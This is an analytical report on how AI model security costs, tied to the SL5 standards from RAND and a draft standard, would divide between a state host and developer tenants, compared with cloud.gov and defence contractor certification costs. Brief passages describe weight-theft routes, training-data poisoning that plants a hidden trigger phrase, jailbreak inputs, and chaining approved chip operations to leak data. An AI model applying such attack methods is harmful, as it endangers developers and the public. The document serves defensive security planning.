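# Security costs that stay with AI developers when the state hosts their training compute

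## What a state-run training facility is meant to protect

Frontier AI developers train the most advanced AI models that current technology allows. They use large data centres with thousands of specialised chips, and the product is a set of learned numbers that would fit on a shelf of storage drives. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want a copy. Keeping them out takes shielded buildings, guards, unusual hardware and a security team with experience of state hackers. Much of that costs about the same whether a developer employs fifty people or five thousand, so the burden is greatest for small developers.

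One remedy would be state-hosted training compute, in which a government builds a single very secure data centre and lets several developers train their models there. The state body that runs the facility is the host, and a developer that trains there is a tenant. The host would pay the largest fixed cost once for all tenants. Each tenant would still bear some security spending, delay and lost productivity, which together make up its residual security cost. If this cost takes a smaller share of the budget as a firm grows, security still has economies of scale, and large developers keep part of their advantage even when all developers train at the state's facility.

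### Weights and insights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, examines how developers might protect them from theft. It starts from the fact that a thief avoids the expense of developing the model. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting research and data. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only the weights, the architecture (the structure the numbers fit into, which the weights may themselves reveal) and enough chips. RAND estimated that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The original developer's monitoring and usage limits would no longer apply to the stolen copy.

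RAND also focused on weights because defenders have a fair chance of protecting them. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes an illicit transfer easier to notice or block, and most people who work with a model never need to read the weights directly. A developer can therefore keep copies in only a few places and monitor the data leaving them. The same properties make weights suitable for a state facility to protect, because such a large file has to be stored in a building that the host can guard.

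Much of what a developer knows has no such fixed location. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's approach to algorithmic insights, meaning techniques or pieces of design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a new architecture, a better method for cleaning training data, and a cheaper way to run a finished model. The paper cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

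Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to a rival with chips, data and engineers, who can apply it to every model they train afterwards. An insight may also be very small, and it can exist in code, a slide deck and several people's memories at once. Experts at the workshop behind the study thought that even a transformative insight could leak through an overheard phone call, which guarding a data centre does little to prevent.

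### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, catalogued 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined a Security Level (SL) for each class. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has all the safeguards of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | What it should stop | Typical attackers | Some of what the level adds |
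|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort | Professional hackers working alone, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying of weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
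| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies that can mount such operations more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations to which the strongest states give priority | Complete network isolation for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

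Insider threat, which enters the scale at SL3, means theft or sabotage by someone with legitimate access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker at the top of the scale as comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. RAND describes an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of these operations.

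Eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but open to states. A developer that has only defended itself against criminals may never have planned for these eight, and a state host should be best placed to defend against them.

RAND's experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they agreed less about SL4 and SL5. Their views on those levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They argued most about the measures that most reduce productivity and collaboration. They also agreed more readily on which measures belonged in a level than on which contributed most to security, so a host that wanted to spare its tenants the less useful measures would have little guidance on which to drop.

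RAND applied its security levels to five settings: training, research on trained models, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and operation on another organisation's premises. A training facility covers only the first. RAND found that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, and a less guarded second copy of the weights lets a thief bypass every safeguard on the first. If a tenant trains a model at SL5 and then copies it to an ordinary SL2 server to sell access, a thief will target the server, so the weights effectively have SL2 protection regardless of how much the host spent.

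### The draft standard for SL5

RAND offered benchmarks for security teams to adapt and said explicitly that they were not a complete standard. Thiergart and five co-authors have begun to write one. Their version 0.1, dated March 2026 and labelled a preliminary draft, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. A small core team leads about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators, and a separate group of executives steers the effort. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), with a note that being listed does not signify endorsement.

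The task force wants developers to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of bringing SL5 into force within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to adopt SL5 now. (The group's introduction to itself, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months.) In the first version, Thiergart and colleagues therefore concentrate on work that takes years and cannot be rushed, chiefly buildings, hardware and the organisational capacity to vet and monitor people.

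The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. For each control it covers, it reprints the government's text and adds SL5's requirements. It leaves out most of the controls that any high-security organisation would need anyway, and later versions will map those from the rules for US defence systems. A developer that used version 0.1 alone to estimate the cost of its obligations would therefore underestimate it.

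The draft protects more than RAND's study did. RAND dealt only with the theft or copying of weights. Thiergart and colleagues start from "covered models", the ones that a developer has designated as capable enough to need SL5, and then add three further assets:

- research and software that would help an adversary build something comparable;
- the inputs to a model, through which an attacker could poison it or plant a hidden flaw;
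- its outputs, from which an attacker could train an imitation.

The facility is meant to keep all of these intact and available as well as secret. The main case considered is a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and would gain more from using a model in that research than from selling it to customers. The SL5 network therefore supports development, training and internal use, and has no connection to the outside world.

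Any system that can reach protected information must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area that follows the US government's rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings accredited for its most closely held intelligence. Systems that directly access the weights of covered models belong in a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network within a single facility. Red Zones may be in several cities and may include a developer's offices. So even on paper, a host that secures only the data centre secures only part of the area that needs protection.

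The authors say they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in incoming data, or whether long-distance links protected by several layers of encryption can withstand a state attacker. Evidence on any of these questions could change the requirements. The first two apply as much to a tenant in a state facility as to a developer that runs its own.

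### Proposals for state help

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study of model weights, makes the fullest case for a state-built facility in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Nevo argues that the market will not produce enough security by itself. A company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its model. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security will also fall behind rivals that do not.

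Nevo's answer is a programme of two to three years, led from the White House, with five areas of work:

- **Software.** The NSA and the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, would develop ways to audit AI companies' code and pass them on to the companies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund methods for rewriting insecure code and for proving mathematically that programs behave as intended.
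- **Hardware.** The government would share its technology against tampering and leaking signals, fund more secure chips, and map the supply chain down to shipping routes.
- **Personnel.** CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency would design screening for staff with sensitive access, which might need changes to employment law. The nuclear industry provides a precedent.
- **Facilities.** Agencies would study feasibility, run small pilots and then build full-scale SL5 data centres.
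- **Security operations.** The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise, and intelligence agencies would warn companies of real threats.

The facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with private organisations, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The pilots would run finished models but would not carry out pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. They could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out, after training, to need strong protection. Nevo doesn't limit the full-scale centres in this way, which implies that developers would train there, but never quite says so. Nevo also doesn't specify who could become a tenant or on what terms. The argument for the facilities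 is based on national security, and relief for small developers would be a side effect that depends on how the government allocated space.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) presents a more recent design for SL5 facilities, but it covers only inference (running a trained model), not training. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. RAND holds that builders could start today with proven technology, and it urges them to begin detailed design and prototypes.

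In 2024 RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Its newer optimism about inference centres is easier to reconcile with that judgement given the design's restrictions, which include fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND also recommends the centres only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A finished model can run on fixed software, but researchers change their code all the time during a training run, so the optimism about inference does not carry over to a shared training facility.

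Other proposals offer rules or services without any building at all. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew up four options for AI:

- Congress could impose standards on developers of high-risk models, including protection against state attackers, with a new institute in the Department of Commerce to enforce them.
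- Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that had earned a security authorisation.
- The industry could run its own certification scheme.
- Government and developers could simply cooperate, for instance by sharing intelligence and by widening access to the government's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and its vetting programmes.

None of these would host a training run, but the fourth includes services a tenant might want in addition to hosting, especially vetting.

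Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms, and they want any regime to scale its demands to a developer's risk and capacity. They rate the statutory option best for security but worst for the burden on industry. The case for state hosting is strongest under the statutory option. If the law required every developer of a high-risk model to withstand foreign intelligence services, a small developer without access to a shared facility would have to build its own or leave the field. Under the voluntary options, it could accept the risk of weaker security, so a place in a state data centre would be less valuable to it.

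### Developers' security in 2026

The SL5 Task Force states that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and expects that on the present course AI systems will be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers "might already" follow the lower-level measures for protecting insights. They judge that developers could probably start today on the third of their five levels, which adds insider-threat programmes and divided networks. The fourth and fifth levels would change how an organisation works and might need government support.

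Neither source claims to have inspected a particular company, so these are informed impressions. They describe the frontier developers, not the smaller firms that a shared facility would supposedly help. Nevo is harsher about the large developers, complaining that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures. But that criticism concerns earlier editions of the two companies' safety frameworks, so it is poor evidence for 2026.

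Some of the shortfall lies in equipment that no developer controls. Thiergart and colleagues find that the AI chips now on sale fall short of SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a secure area in the separate general-purpose processor to protect data in memory, whereas SL5 would require the AI chip to enforce that protection alone. Manufacturers also design chips on the assumption that attackers won't have physical access to them, and new security features take years to reach a product. A state host would buy from the same manufacturers, so it would start with the same gap, although manufacturers might be more willing to listen to a government that ordered chips for several tenants at once than to a small developer.

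As of early October 2026, there seems to be no public report of a frontier developer training a model in a state-run facility built to SL4 or SL5. This is weak evidence that none has done so, since a government might keep such an arrangement secret, but it fits with what the people closest to the work are doing. RAND was still calling for prototypes in August, and only for inference. MATS, a research training programme, describes the SL5 team as building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers and gives 2028 as the target.

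The federal government already has a role in one very large private project. According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, OpenAI has committed to lease 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years at a campus in southern Ohio. SB Energy, a private company, is developing the campus, and the Department of Energy is leasing the land, a former uranium enrichment site, to an SB Energy affiliate. The newsletter describes the government as a landlord, but not as running the data centre or being responsible for its security, as a host would be.

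## Which safeguards the host takes over and which stay with the tenant

A host can protect weights only while they are in its building, so how much of the security work it takes over depends on how much of a model's development and use happens there. A training facility fully covers one of the five settings RAND considered.

Throughout a training run, the weights stay on the host's chips, in its facility and on its isolated network. The host provides all their physical protection, but the tenant still decides which people and which code can access them.

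RAND uses "research" to mean work on large finished models, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and not experiments on small ones. The same building could cover this work. Thiergart and colleagues place both fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, in the weight enclave alongside training. But the tenant would have to keep its chips after the training run, and a host with other developers waiting may want them back. The researchers might also work from offices that the host does not guard. Internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the finished model, has the same problem, because the enclave can run the model but the answers have to reach staff who may be in another city.

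Selling access to the public is harder still. It includes answering queries over the internet, reporting the probability that the model assigned to each token, and fine-tuning models for customers. A facility with no outside connection can do none of these things. RAND's SL5 benchmark exempts weights in production use from complete isolation, and RAND wrote in 2024 that developers would need more research before they could run such a service at SL5. It suggested devices with an interface designed for machine learning, modelled on hardware security modules, which are sealed units that use a secret key without releasing it.

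In the last setting, on-premises deployment, the weights leave for another organisation's machines, which the host does not protect at all.

### Where training ends

These settings are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Pretraining fits the usual picture of training, with data going in and weights coming out. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same computation used to serve customers, and it happens on a very large scale. In many of the tasks, the model may also write and run code, search the web or operate other software.

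The draft SL5 standard would split this work between the weight enclave and the rest of the SL5 network. Generating attempts requires direct access to the weights, so it belongs in the enclave. But the enclave may run only tested and signed code, which excludes programs the model has just written. Thiergart and colleagues allow such programs to run in confined environments elsewhere on the network. They are describing models that carry out AI research, but the same rule seems to cover coding exercises in reinforcement learning. Each attempt would then have to leave the enclave, run outside it and send back a result, and the outgoing traffic would use up some of the enclave's capped bandwidth. Tasks that need the live internet would be impossible, but the tenant could build offline copies of websites and bring them in as data.

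The host therefore has to decide whether to offer only pretraining or reinforcement learning as well, a choice Nevo's proposal leaves open. If it offers only pretraining, the tenant must move the weights elsewhere for reinforcement learning. To avoid weakening their protection, the tenant then needs a second facility of the same standard, which is the expense that hosting was supposed to spare it. If the host includes reinforcement learning, it has to provide the confined environments and a way to bring in new tasks throughout the run, and it ends up running a good part of the developer's research infrastructure.

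A tenant could not easily avoid the problem by splitting a run between the state facility and its usual cloud provider. The draft bans direct network links between weight enclaves in different facilities and requires anything too large for the outbound limit to travel on encrypted storage devices. Training one model at several sites requires them to exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights that each site has calculated. A full gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model, and a cap that stops the model from leaving will stop the gradient too.

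Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites "may prove infeasible" under this limit, or may need methods very different from today's. One idea, which they call speculative, is to run reinforcement learning at separate sites and carry the gradients between them once a day. Encrypted long-distance links could replace the storage devices only if they turned out to withstand a state attacker.

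This means a tenant's whole run has to fit at a single state-hosted site. A small developer's run probably would, but the largest developers are more likely to need more computing power than one site can supply, so the requirement would restrict them more than their smaller rivals.

### Dividing the draft standard between host and tenant

The US government already has a way of dividing security work between a host and its tenants, called control inheritance, in which a tenant counts a safeguard run by its host as its own. *Security Control Spotlight*, an explainer on a specialist site about federal security procedures, describes how this changed assessments for customers of authorised cloud services. Previously, an assessor had to visit the data centre and check its "gates, guards and guns" for every system, even if the same assessor had already been there for another one. Now the provider's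 authorisation covers the building, maintenance and storage media for all its customers.

FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, limits which controls a provider may claim to inherit from the services it builds on. Those services must themselves be FedRAMP-authorised. If the provider relies on anyone else for a control, it remains fully responsible for that control, even though the other organisation does the work. A provider also cannot wholly inherit the first control in each family, which requires written policies and procedures, because it must at least describe its own role.

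Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for a single organisation responsible for all 43 controls, so it does not divide them between a host and a tenant. The division below is inferred from who would own or understand what needs protection.

| Group | Safeguard | What the host would do | What the tenant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Building and guards | Build sealed rooms with double-door entrances and alarms, and respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the room stores its material | Follow the entry rules |
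| Host | Shielding and power | Block radio emissions, condition the power supply so that it reveals nothing, and install shielded racks in weight enclaves | Manage without wireless devices, cameras or microphones |
| Host | AI chips | Put security features into contracts before manufacturers finish a design, test a sample on delivery, and inspect for counterfeits and tampering | Adapt its software to the chips that the host has bought |
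| Shared | Network boundary | Build the isolated network and enforce the limits on outgoing data | Decide what has to cross the boundary and reduce the volume |
| Shared | Code signing | Provide chips that refuse unsigned code, and protect the signing system | Test its code and approve it for signing |
| Shared | Data screening | Run the staging area and the detectors | Judge doubtful material and replace what the detectors reject |
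| Shared | Logging | Record events on the chips, the network and the doors | Record its researchers' actions and explain unusual ones |
| Tenant | Role designation | Set minimum rules for the site | Assign every position a sensitivity level and review it each year |
| Tenant | Access decisions | Enforce the tenant's decisions technically | Choose who may work with the weights, and require two people to approve critical operations |
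| Tenant | Its own code | Offer testing tools | Find and correct flaws |
| Tenant | Its own suppliers | Vet the suppliers of the building and hardware | List and assess its own, and pass security duties down through their contracts |

A state could do some of the host's work better than a rich developer could. Only the government and its contractors can use NSA-certified network encryptors, which meet a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft, or the Trusted Foundry programme, a government scheme for obtaining chips from vetted manufacturers. The draft also lets a developer's own chief security officer certify a facility, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this provides meaningful assurance. The government could accredit a state facility instead. These advantages would benefit large and small tenants alike.

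Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which is a complication for tenants sharing a data centre but not for a developer that has its own. Competing developers can share a hall and most of its costs if separate racks are enough. If each tenant needs a separate building, the host has to repeat much of the construction for every one of them, and small tenants lose some of the saving.

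Shared controls can leave the tenant with more work than the word "shared" suggests. Code signing, for example, is meant to ensure that the chips run only approved programs, but an attacker who controls the surrounding computer might combine several small, approved operations so that together they leak data. The draft mentions two possible defences. The chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved order, or the tenant could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together. Both require detailed knowledge of the tenant's workload, and the second also requires rewriting the tenant's code. The host could supply tools and advice, but to do the whole job it would have to read some of the tenant's most valuable software.

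### Screening incoming data

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data much like hardware from a supplier, since an attacker could have tampered with either before it arrived. For example, someone might publish text designed to make any model trained on it behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase.

Under the draft, all outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors search it for poisoned training examples, jailbreak attempts (inputs meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other hostile material. Data that passes can move inside, and the rest goes into quarantine. People then review either everything in quarantine or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors are working. The rule covers anything a model might take in, including test questions, code, configuration files, images and audio.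 The organisation must also keep examples of the attacks it finds and record which detector version checked which data, so it can rescan old data when the detectors improve.

A host is well placed to run much of this. The staging area is part of the building, and the detectors cost a lot to develop regardless of how much data they check. No existing detector is reliable against a sophisticated attacker, so the draft also tells organisations to invest in research on better ones. A small developer could hardly afford that research. A central service could use an attack on one tenant's data to improve protection for the others.

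Human review is harder to hand over. RAND reported a rumour that the training data for GPT-4 exceeded 10 terabytes. If a detector flagged a thousandth of 10 terabytes of text, the quarantine would hold 10 gigabytes, or more than a billion words. One person reading at an ordinary pace would need about 60 working years to finish it. Reviewers would have to rely on samples, and someone familiar with the data would still have to decide whether an odd file was an attack and whether removing it would damage the model. The workload depends on how much data the developer uses and how often the detectors raise false alarms. A firm of fifty people that trains on as much text as a firm of five thousand would therefore have a similar amount to review, with far fewer people to do it.

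Central screening would also let the host see what each tenant trains on. Developers regard the choice and cleaning of data as part of their competitive advantage, so some may prefer to screen their own data, even though they would then have to pay for the detectors.

### What customers of a government cloud inherit

American agencies already inherit security controls from cloud.gov, a government platform where they run websites and other applications. Amazon supplies the hardware, the cloud.gov team maintains the operating systems, monitoring and logs, and each agency looks after its own application. 18F (2017), the government software team behind the platform, announced that a system of moderate sensitivity needed 325 controls. The platform handled 269 of them, or 83%, and shared another 41 with the customer. The customer alone handled the remaining 15, such as making backups.

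*FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process*, cloud.gov's current guide for agencies, lists 323 controls, of which the platform fully handles about 155 and shares 98. That leaves about 70 for the customer, nearly five times as many as in 2017. The guide also states that agencies can inherit or share about 60% of the controls, but 155 and 98 add up to 78% of the total. The lower figure may come from an older cloud.gov page, *FedRAMP Authorized*, which lists 155 "fully or partially inheritable" controls out of at least 261, or 59%. If the 155 already include shared controls, the platform fully handles fewer than the current guide indicates.

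Some of the change since 2017 may come from the government's 2020 revision of its catalogue, and some may only be relabelling. In *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021), the cloud.gov team corrected the inheritance status of nine controls. Penetration testing went from partly inherited to not inherited. A control on internet telephony went from not inherited to inherited because cloud.gov does not support it. The notice mentions no change in the platform, so the team presumably did the same security work before and after the corrections.

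The customer's share also depends on how much software it brings. GSA, the agency that runs cloud.gov, explains this for cloud services in general in its *Cloud Security* guidance. Under cloud.gov's *Shared Responsibility Model*, a customer that uses the platform's standard software looks after its own application, settings and data. If it replaces the software that runs the application, it must also keep that software up to date. If it brings a complete container, which packages the application with most of the system software beneath it, it is also responsible for security updates to that system software.

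An AI developer would be closer to the container customer, since it would bring its own training software and often low-level programs written for particular chips. The 83% from 2017 is therefore a poor guide to what it could inherit. Cloud.gov also accepts only systems of low or moderate sensitivity, far below SL5.

The draft SL5 standard gives a similarly rough answer. Under the division in the table, a state host would take over about half of the standard's 43 controls, and the tenant would be solely responsible for about a fifth. But version 0.1 emphasises buildings and hardware, which are the host's main work, so the host's share could well fall once later versions add the ordinary controls on accounts, software and records.

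Even an exact count of controls would be a poor measure of cost. The double doors at the entrance are one control, and so is screening everyone who works for the developer. The host pays for the doors once, but the tenant has to screen each new employee and rescreen them for as long as they stay. A shared control also counts once, though it can require separate work from the host and the tenant. On cloud.gov, for example, the platform team scans the infrastructure for vulnerabilities and the customer scans its own application. The tenant may also pay for inherited controls through what the host charges for its chips.

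Cloud.gov also measures the benefit in time. Its guide *Security & Compliance Benefits* estimates that a new system can receive permission to operate in 6 to 12 weeks, compared with 6 to 18 months by the traditional route. This is a provider's estimate for its own service, and it covers only the wait for approval. A tenant in a state training facility would face further delays whenever it changed its code or brought in new data after approval. The published counts don't show how long those delays would last or how many people would have to work on them.

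## How security cost varies with the size of the developer

How heavily the tenant's share of the work weighs on it depends on its size and on what makes each cost grow. A simple formula for a developer's yearly security cost, S, sorts the costs in this way:

S = H + R + v·n + other variable costs

H is the fixed cost that a host can absorb, such as the shielded building and its guards, and R is the fixed cost that stays with the developer. Even a tiny tenant needs someone to run its insider-threat programme and someone to respond to alarms from its own systems. Keeping one such post filled day and night takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks. The number of people with access to protected material is n, and v is the yearly cost per person, including vetting. The other variable costs rise with the amount of data the developer brings in and the number of sites it uses and partners it admits.

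The burden is S divided by the firm's budget.

### Two developers compared

Suppose a large developer has a yearly budget of $20 billion and 4,000 staff, and a small one has $1 billion and 300 staff. All staff have access, H is $500 million, R is $30 million and v is $50,000. These figures are assumed, and the example leaves out the other variable costs.

Without a host, the large developer would pay $530 million in fixed costs and $200 million for its staff, a total of $730 million, or 3.65% of its budget. The small developer would pay the same fixed costs and $15 million for its staff, a total of $545 million, or 54.5% of its budget. If a host takes over H free of charge, the large developer pays $230 million and the small one $45 million. The table also shows what happens if R is zero or $150 million.

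| Case | Large developer's burden | Small developer's burden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No host, R = $30 million | 3.65% | 54.5% | about 15 |
| Free host, R = $30 million | 1.15% | 4.5% | about 4 |
| Free host, R = 0 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Free host, R = $150 million | 1.75% | 16.5% | about 9 |

No firm would devote more than half its budget to security, so without a host the small developer would either train with weaker protection or not train at all. With a host, it could plausibly pay its remaining security costs. Hosting narrows the gap between the shares of budget that the two developers spend on security from about 51 percentage points to about 3. But the small developer still spends nearly four times as large a share as the large one, money it could otherwise have spent on chips and researchers. The size of this relative gap depends on R.

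A fixed cost takes up a share of the small developer's budget 20 times as large as the share it takes of the large developer's, because the small budget is a twentieth of the large one. For a cost per person, the share is only 1.5 times as large, because the small developer has 300 staff per billion dollars of budget and the large one has 200. The ratio between the two developers' total security costs, each measured as a share of budget, therefore lies between 1.5 and 20, and it rises with the proportion of fixed costs in the total. Once the host has taken over H, every further $10 million in R takes 1% of the small developer's budget and 0.05% of the large one's.

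This also affects which further state services would help small developers most. If the state paid half the cost per person, v would fall to $25,000, saving the large developer $100 million and the small one $7.5 million. Their burdens would fall to 0.65% and 3.75%, and the ratio would rise to nearly 6. If the state paid half of R instead, each developer would save $15 million, their burdens would be about 1.1% and 3%, and the ratio would fall below 3. Paying half of R would also cost the state less, at $30 million rather than $107.5 million.

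Real costs are harder to sort into fixed and variable. A large developer trains on more chips, and every extra rack needs shielding, so part of H grows with the training run. To that extent, the example exaggerates the gap between small and large developers when there is no host. Data screening, by contrast, acts like a fixed cost for a small developer that trains on as much text as a large one.

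### What a user fee would change

The example assumes that taxpayers cover H. If the host charges its tenants, the result depends on how it divides the bill.

Charging every tenant an equal fee has the same effect as increasing R. If five tenants split the $500 million equally, each pays $100 million, and the burdens in the example become 1.65% for the large developer and 14.5% for the small one. The small developer is still far better off than it would be on its own, but the ratio between the two burdens rises back to about 9.

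A fee proportional to budget adds equally to both developers' burdens, so the gap in percentage points is the same as with a free host. Charging by the chip-hour would come close to this if both developers spent the same share of their budgets on computing. If the two alone had to cover the $500 million through a proportional fee, each would pay about 2.4% of its budget, bringing their burdens to about 3.5% and 6.9%, a ratio of just under 2.

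But the large developer would then pay $476 million of the $500 million, saving only $24 million a year compared with having its own facility. In return, it would have to share a site with a competitor and follow the host's rules. It might well stay away, and the small developer could not pay for the facility alone. More tenants or a subsidy would lower everyone's fee. Without either, large developers have little reason to join under the fee that is lowest for small ones.

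### What defence contractors pay

US defence contracting offers some evidence on how security costs vary with company size. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) is a rule for checking whether contractors protect the sensitive but unclassified information they handle. Level 1 has 15 basic safeguards. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 more for high-priority programmes that sophisticated attackers are likely to target.

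The rule comes with separate cost estimates for small firms, as defined by each industry's official size standard, and for all larger firms. The last column below shows the small firm's burden as a multiple of the larger firm's, assuming the larger firm's budget is 20 times the small firm's, as in the example of the two developers.

| Cost per firm | Larger firm | Small firm | Ratio of burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
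| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $4,042 | $5,977 | 30 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, over three years | $48,827 | $37,196 | 15 |
| Level 2 outside certification, over three years | $117,768 | $104,670 | 18 |
| Level 3 assessment, over three years | $44,445 | $12,802 | 6 |
| Level 3 safeguards, one-off | $21.1 million | $2.7 million | 2.6 |
| Level 3 safeguards, each year | $4.12 million | $490,000 | 2.4 |

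At the first two levels, proving compliance costs small and larger firms nearly the same, and at Level 1 a small firm pays more than a larger one. The department assumes that small firms hire an outside provider at about $260 an hour, while larger firms use their own IT specialists at about $97. Preparing for outside certification at Level 2 takes a larger firm 282 hours and a small firm 94, but the small firm still pays $20,699, compared with the larger firm's $26,264, because its director and an expensive consultant do all the work. A small AI developer could face the same problem. If it has to buy security expertise by the hour, its v will be higher than a large developer's, and the example of the two developers, which uses one value of v for both, will understate its burden.

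The cost of the safeguards themselves varies much more with size. At Level 3 they would cost a larger firm about eight times as much as a small one, which the department explains by the small firm's simpler and less extensive network. The assessments, which have the strongest economies of scale, are a minor part of the total. Over three years, a small firm at Level 3 would spend about $4.2 million on the additional safeguards and less than $120,000 on all its assessments, including the Level 2 certification that it needs first. The Level 3 figures rest on the judgement of the department's own specialists, so the factor of eight is a rough guess.

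The department left out the cost of the safeguards for Levels 1 and 2, reasoning that firms should already have paid for them because earlier rules had required them since 2016 and 2017. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this omitted work can cost more than the assessment. A firm may need new login tools, encryption and a separate network for protected information, and then has to keep paying for licences, monitoring and security staff. Firms that did not meet the existing standards still had to pay for this work, and CSIS notes that the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation.

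The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026), a federal agency that supports small firms, later published a much higher estimate. It calculated that a small contractor's total costs could reach about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessor and about $388,600 with self-assessment. The Department of Defense had estimated $101,752 and $34,277 for the initial round. The omitted safeguards probably account for most of the difference, but SBA didn't publish a breakdown or a comparable figure for larger firms. The totals are good evidence that certification is only part of what a small firm pays, but they don't show how costs change with firm size. SBA also supported suspending the requirement when it published them.

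That suspension, on 13 July 2026, was mainly due to the programme's effect on small businesses. It stopped the phase that would have required many contractors to get outside certification from November. A binding instruction to contracting officers followed in September, according to *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* from the trade news site MeriTalk. By then the department had reviewed more than 1,100 responses to a request for information. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the requirements were more burdensome for small and medium-sized businesses than for large firms. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems. The department's 2024 estimates are still the only figures here that compare small and larger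 firms directly.

Data on contractors' actual spending would be better evidence than estimates, but they are hard to use for measuring economies of scale. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reported on a 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, in which contractors' security spending had largely stayed the same. This result doesn't show how costs vary with size, because that would require spending as a share of revenue for firms of different sizes.

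Security costs may also push small firms out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, listed smaller contractors leaving the defence market as a risk, according to Mondaq's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report*. CSIS says that a firm seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it can compete, while established contractors already have compliant networks. The burden formula does not account for this because it compares a year's cost with a year's budget. A new AI developer would have to vet its staff and set up secure offices before its first hosted training run, and so before the resulting model earned anything.

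Small contractors also had trouble finding assessors. CSIS counts 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025, while SBA estimates that more than 120,000 small firms would have needed to comply. SBA warned that a rush would have raised prices and delayed certification. A state training facility that relied on a small pool of vetted specialists could cause similar delays, which would hurt a developer with a single product more than one with several.

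Some people who commented on the rule suggested that the Department of Defense provide something close to hosting, with a secure environment where small businesses could operate and a secure cloud for developing software. The department replied that such initiatives were beyond the scope of the programme, so its cost analysis does not estimate what hosting would have saved.

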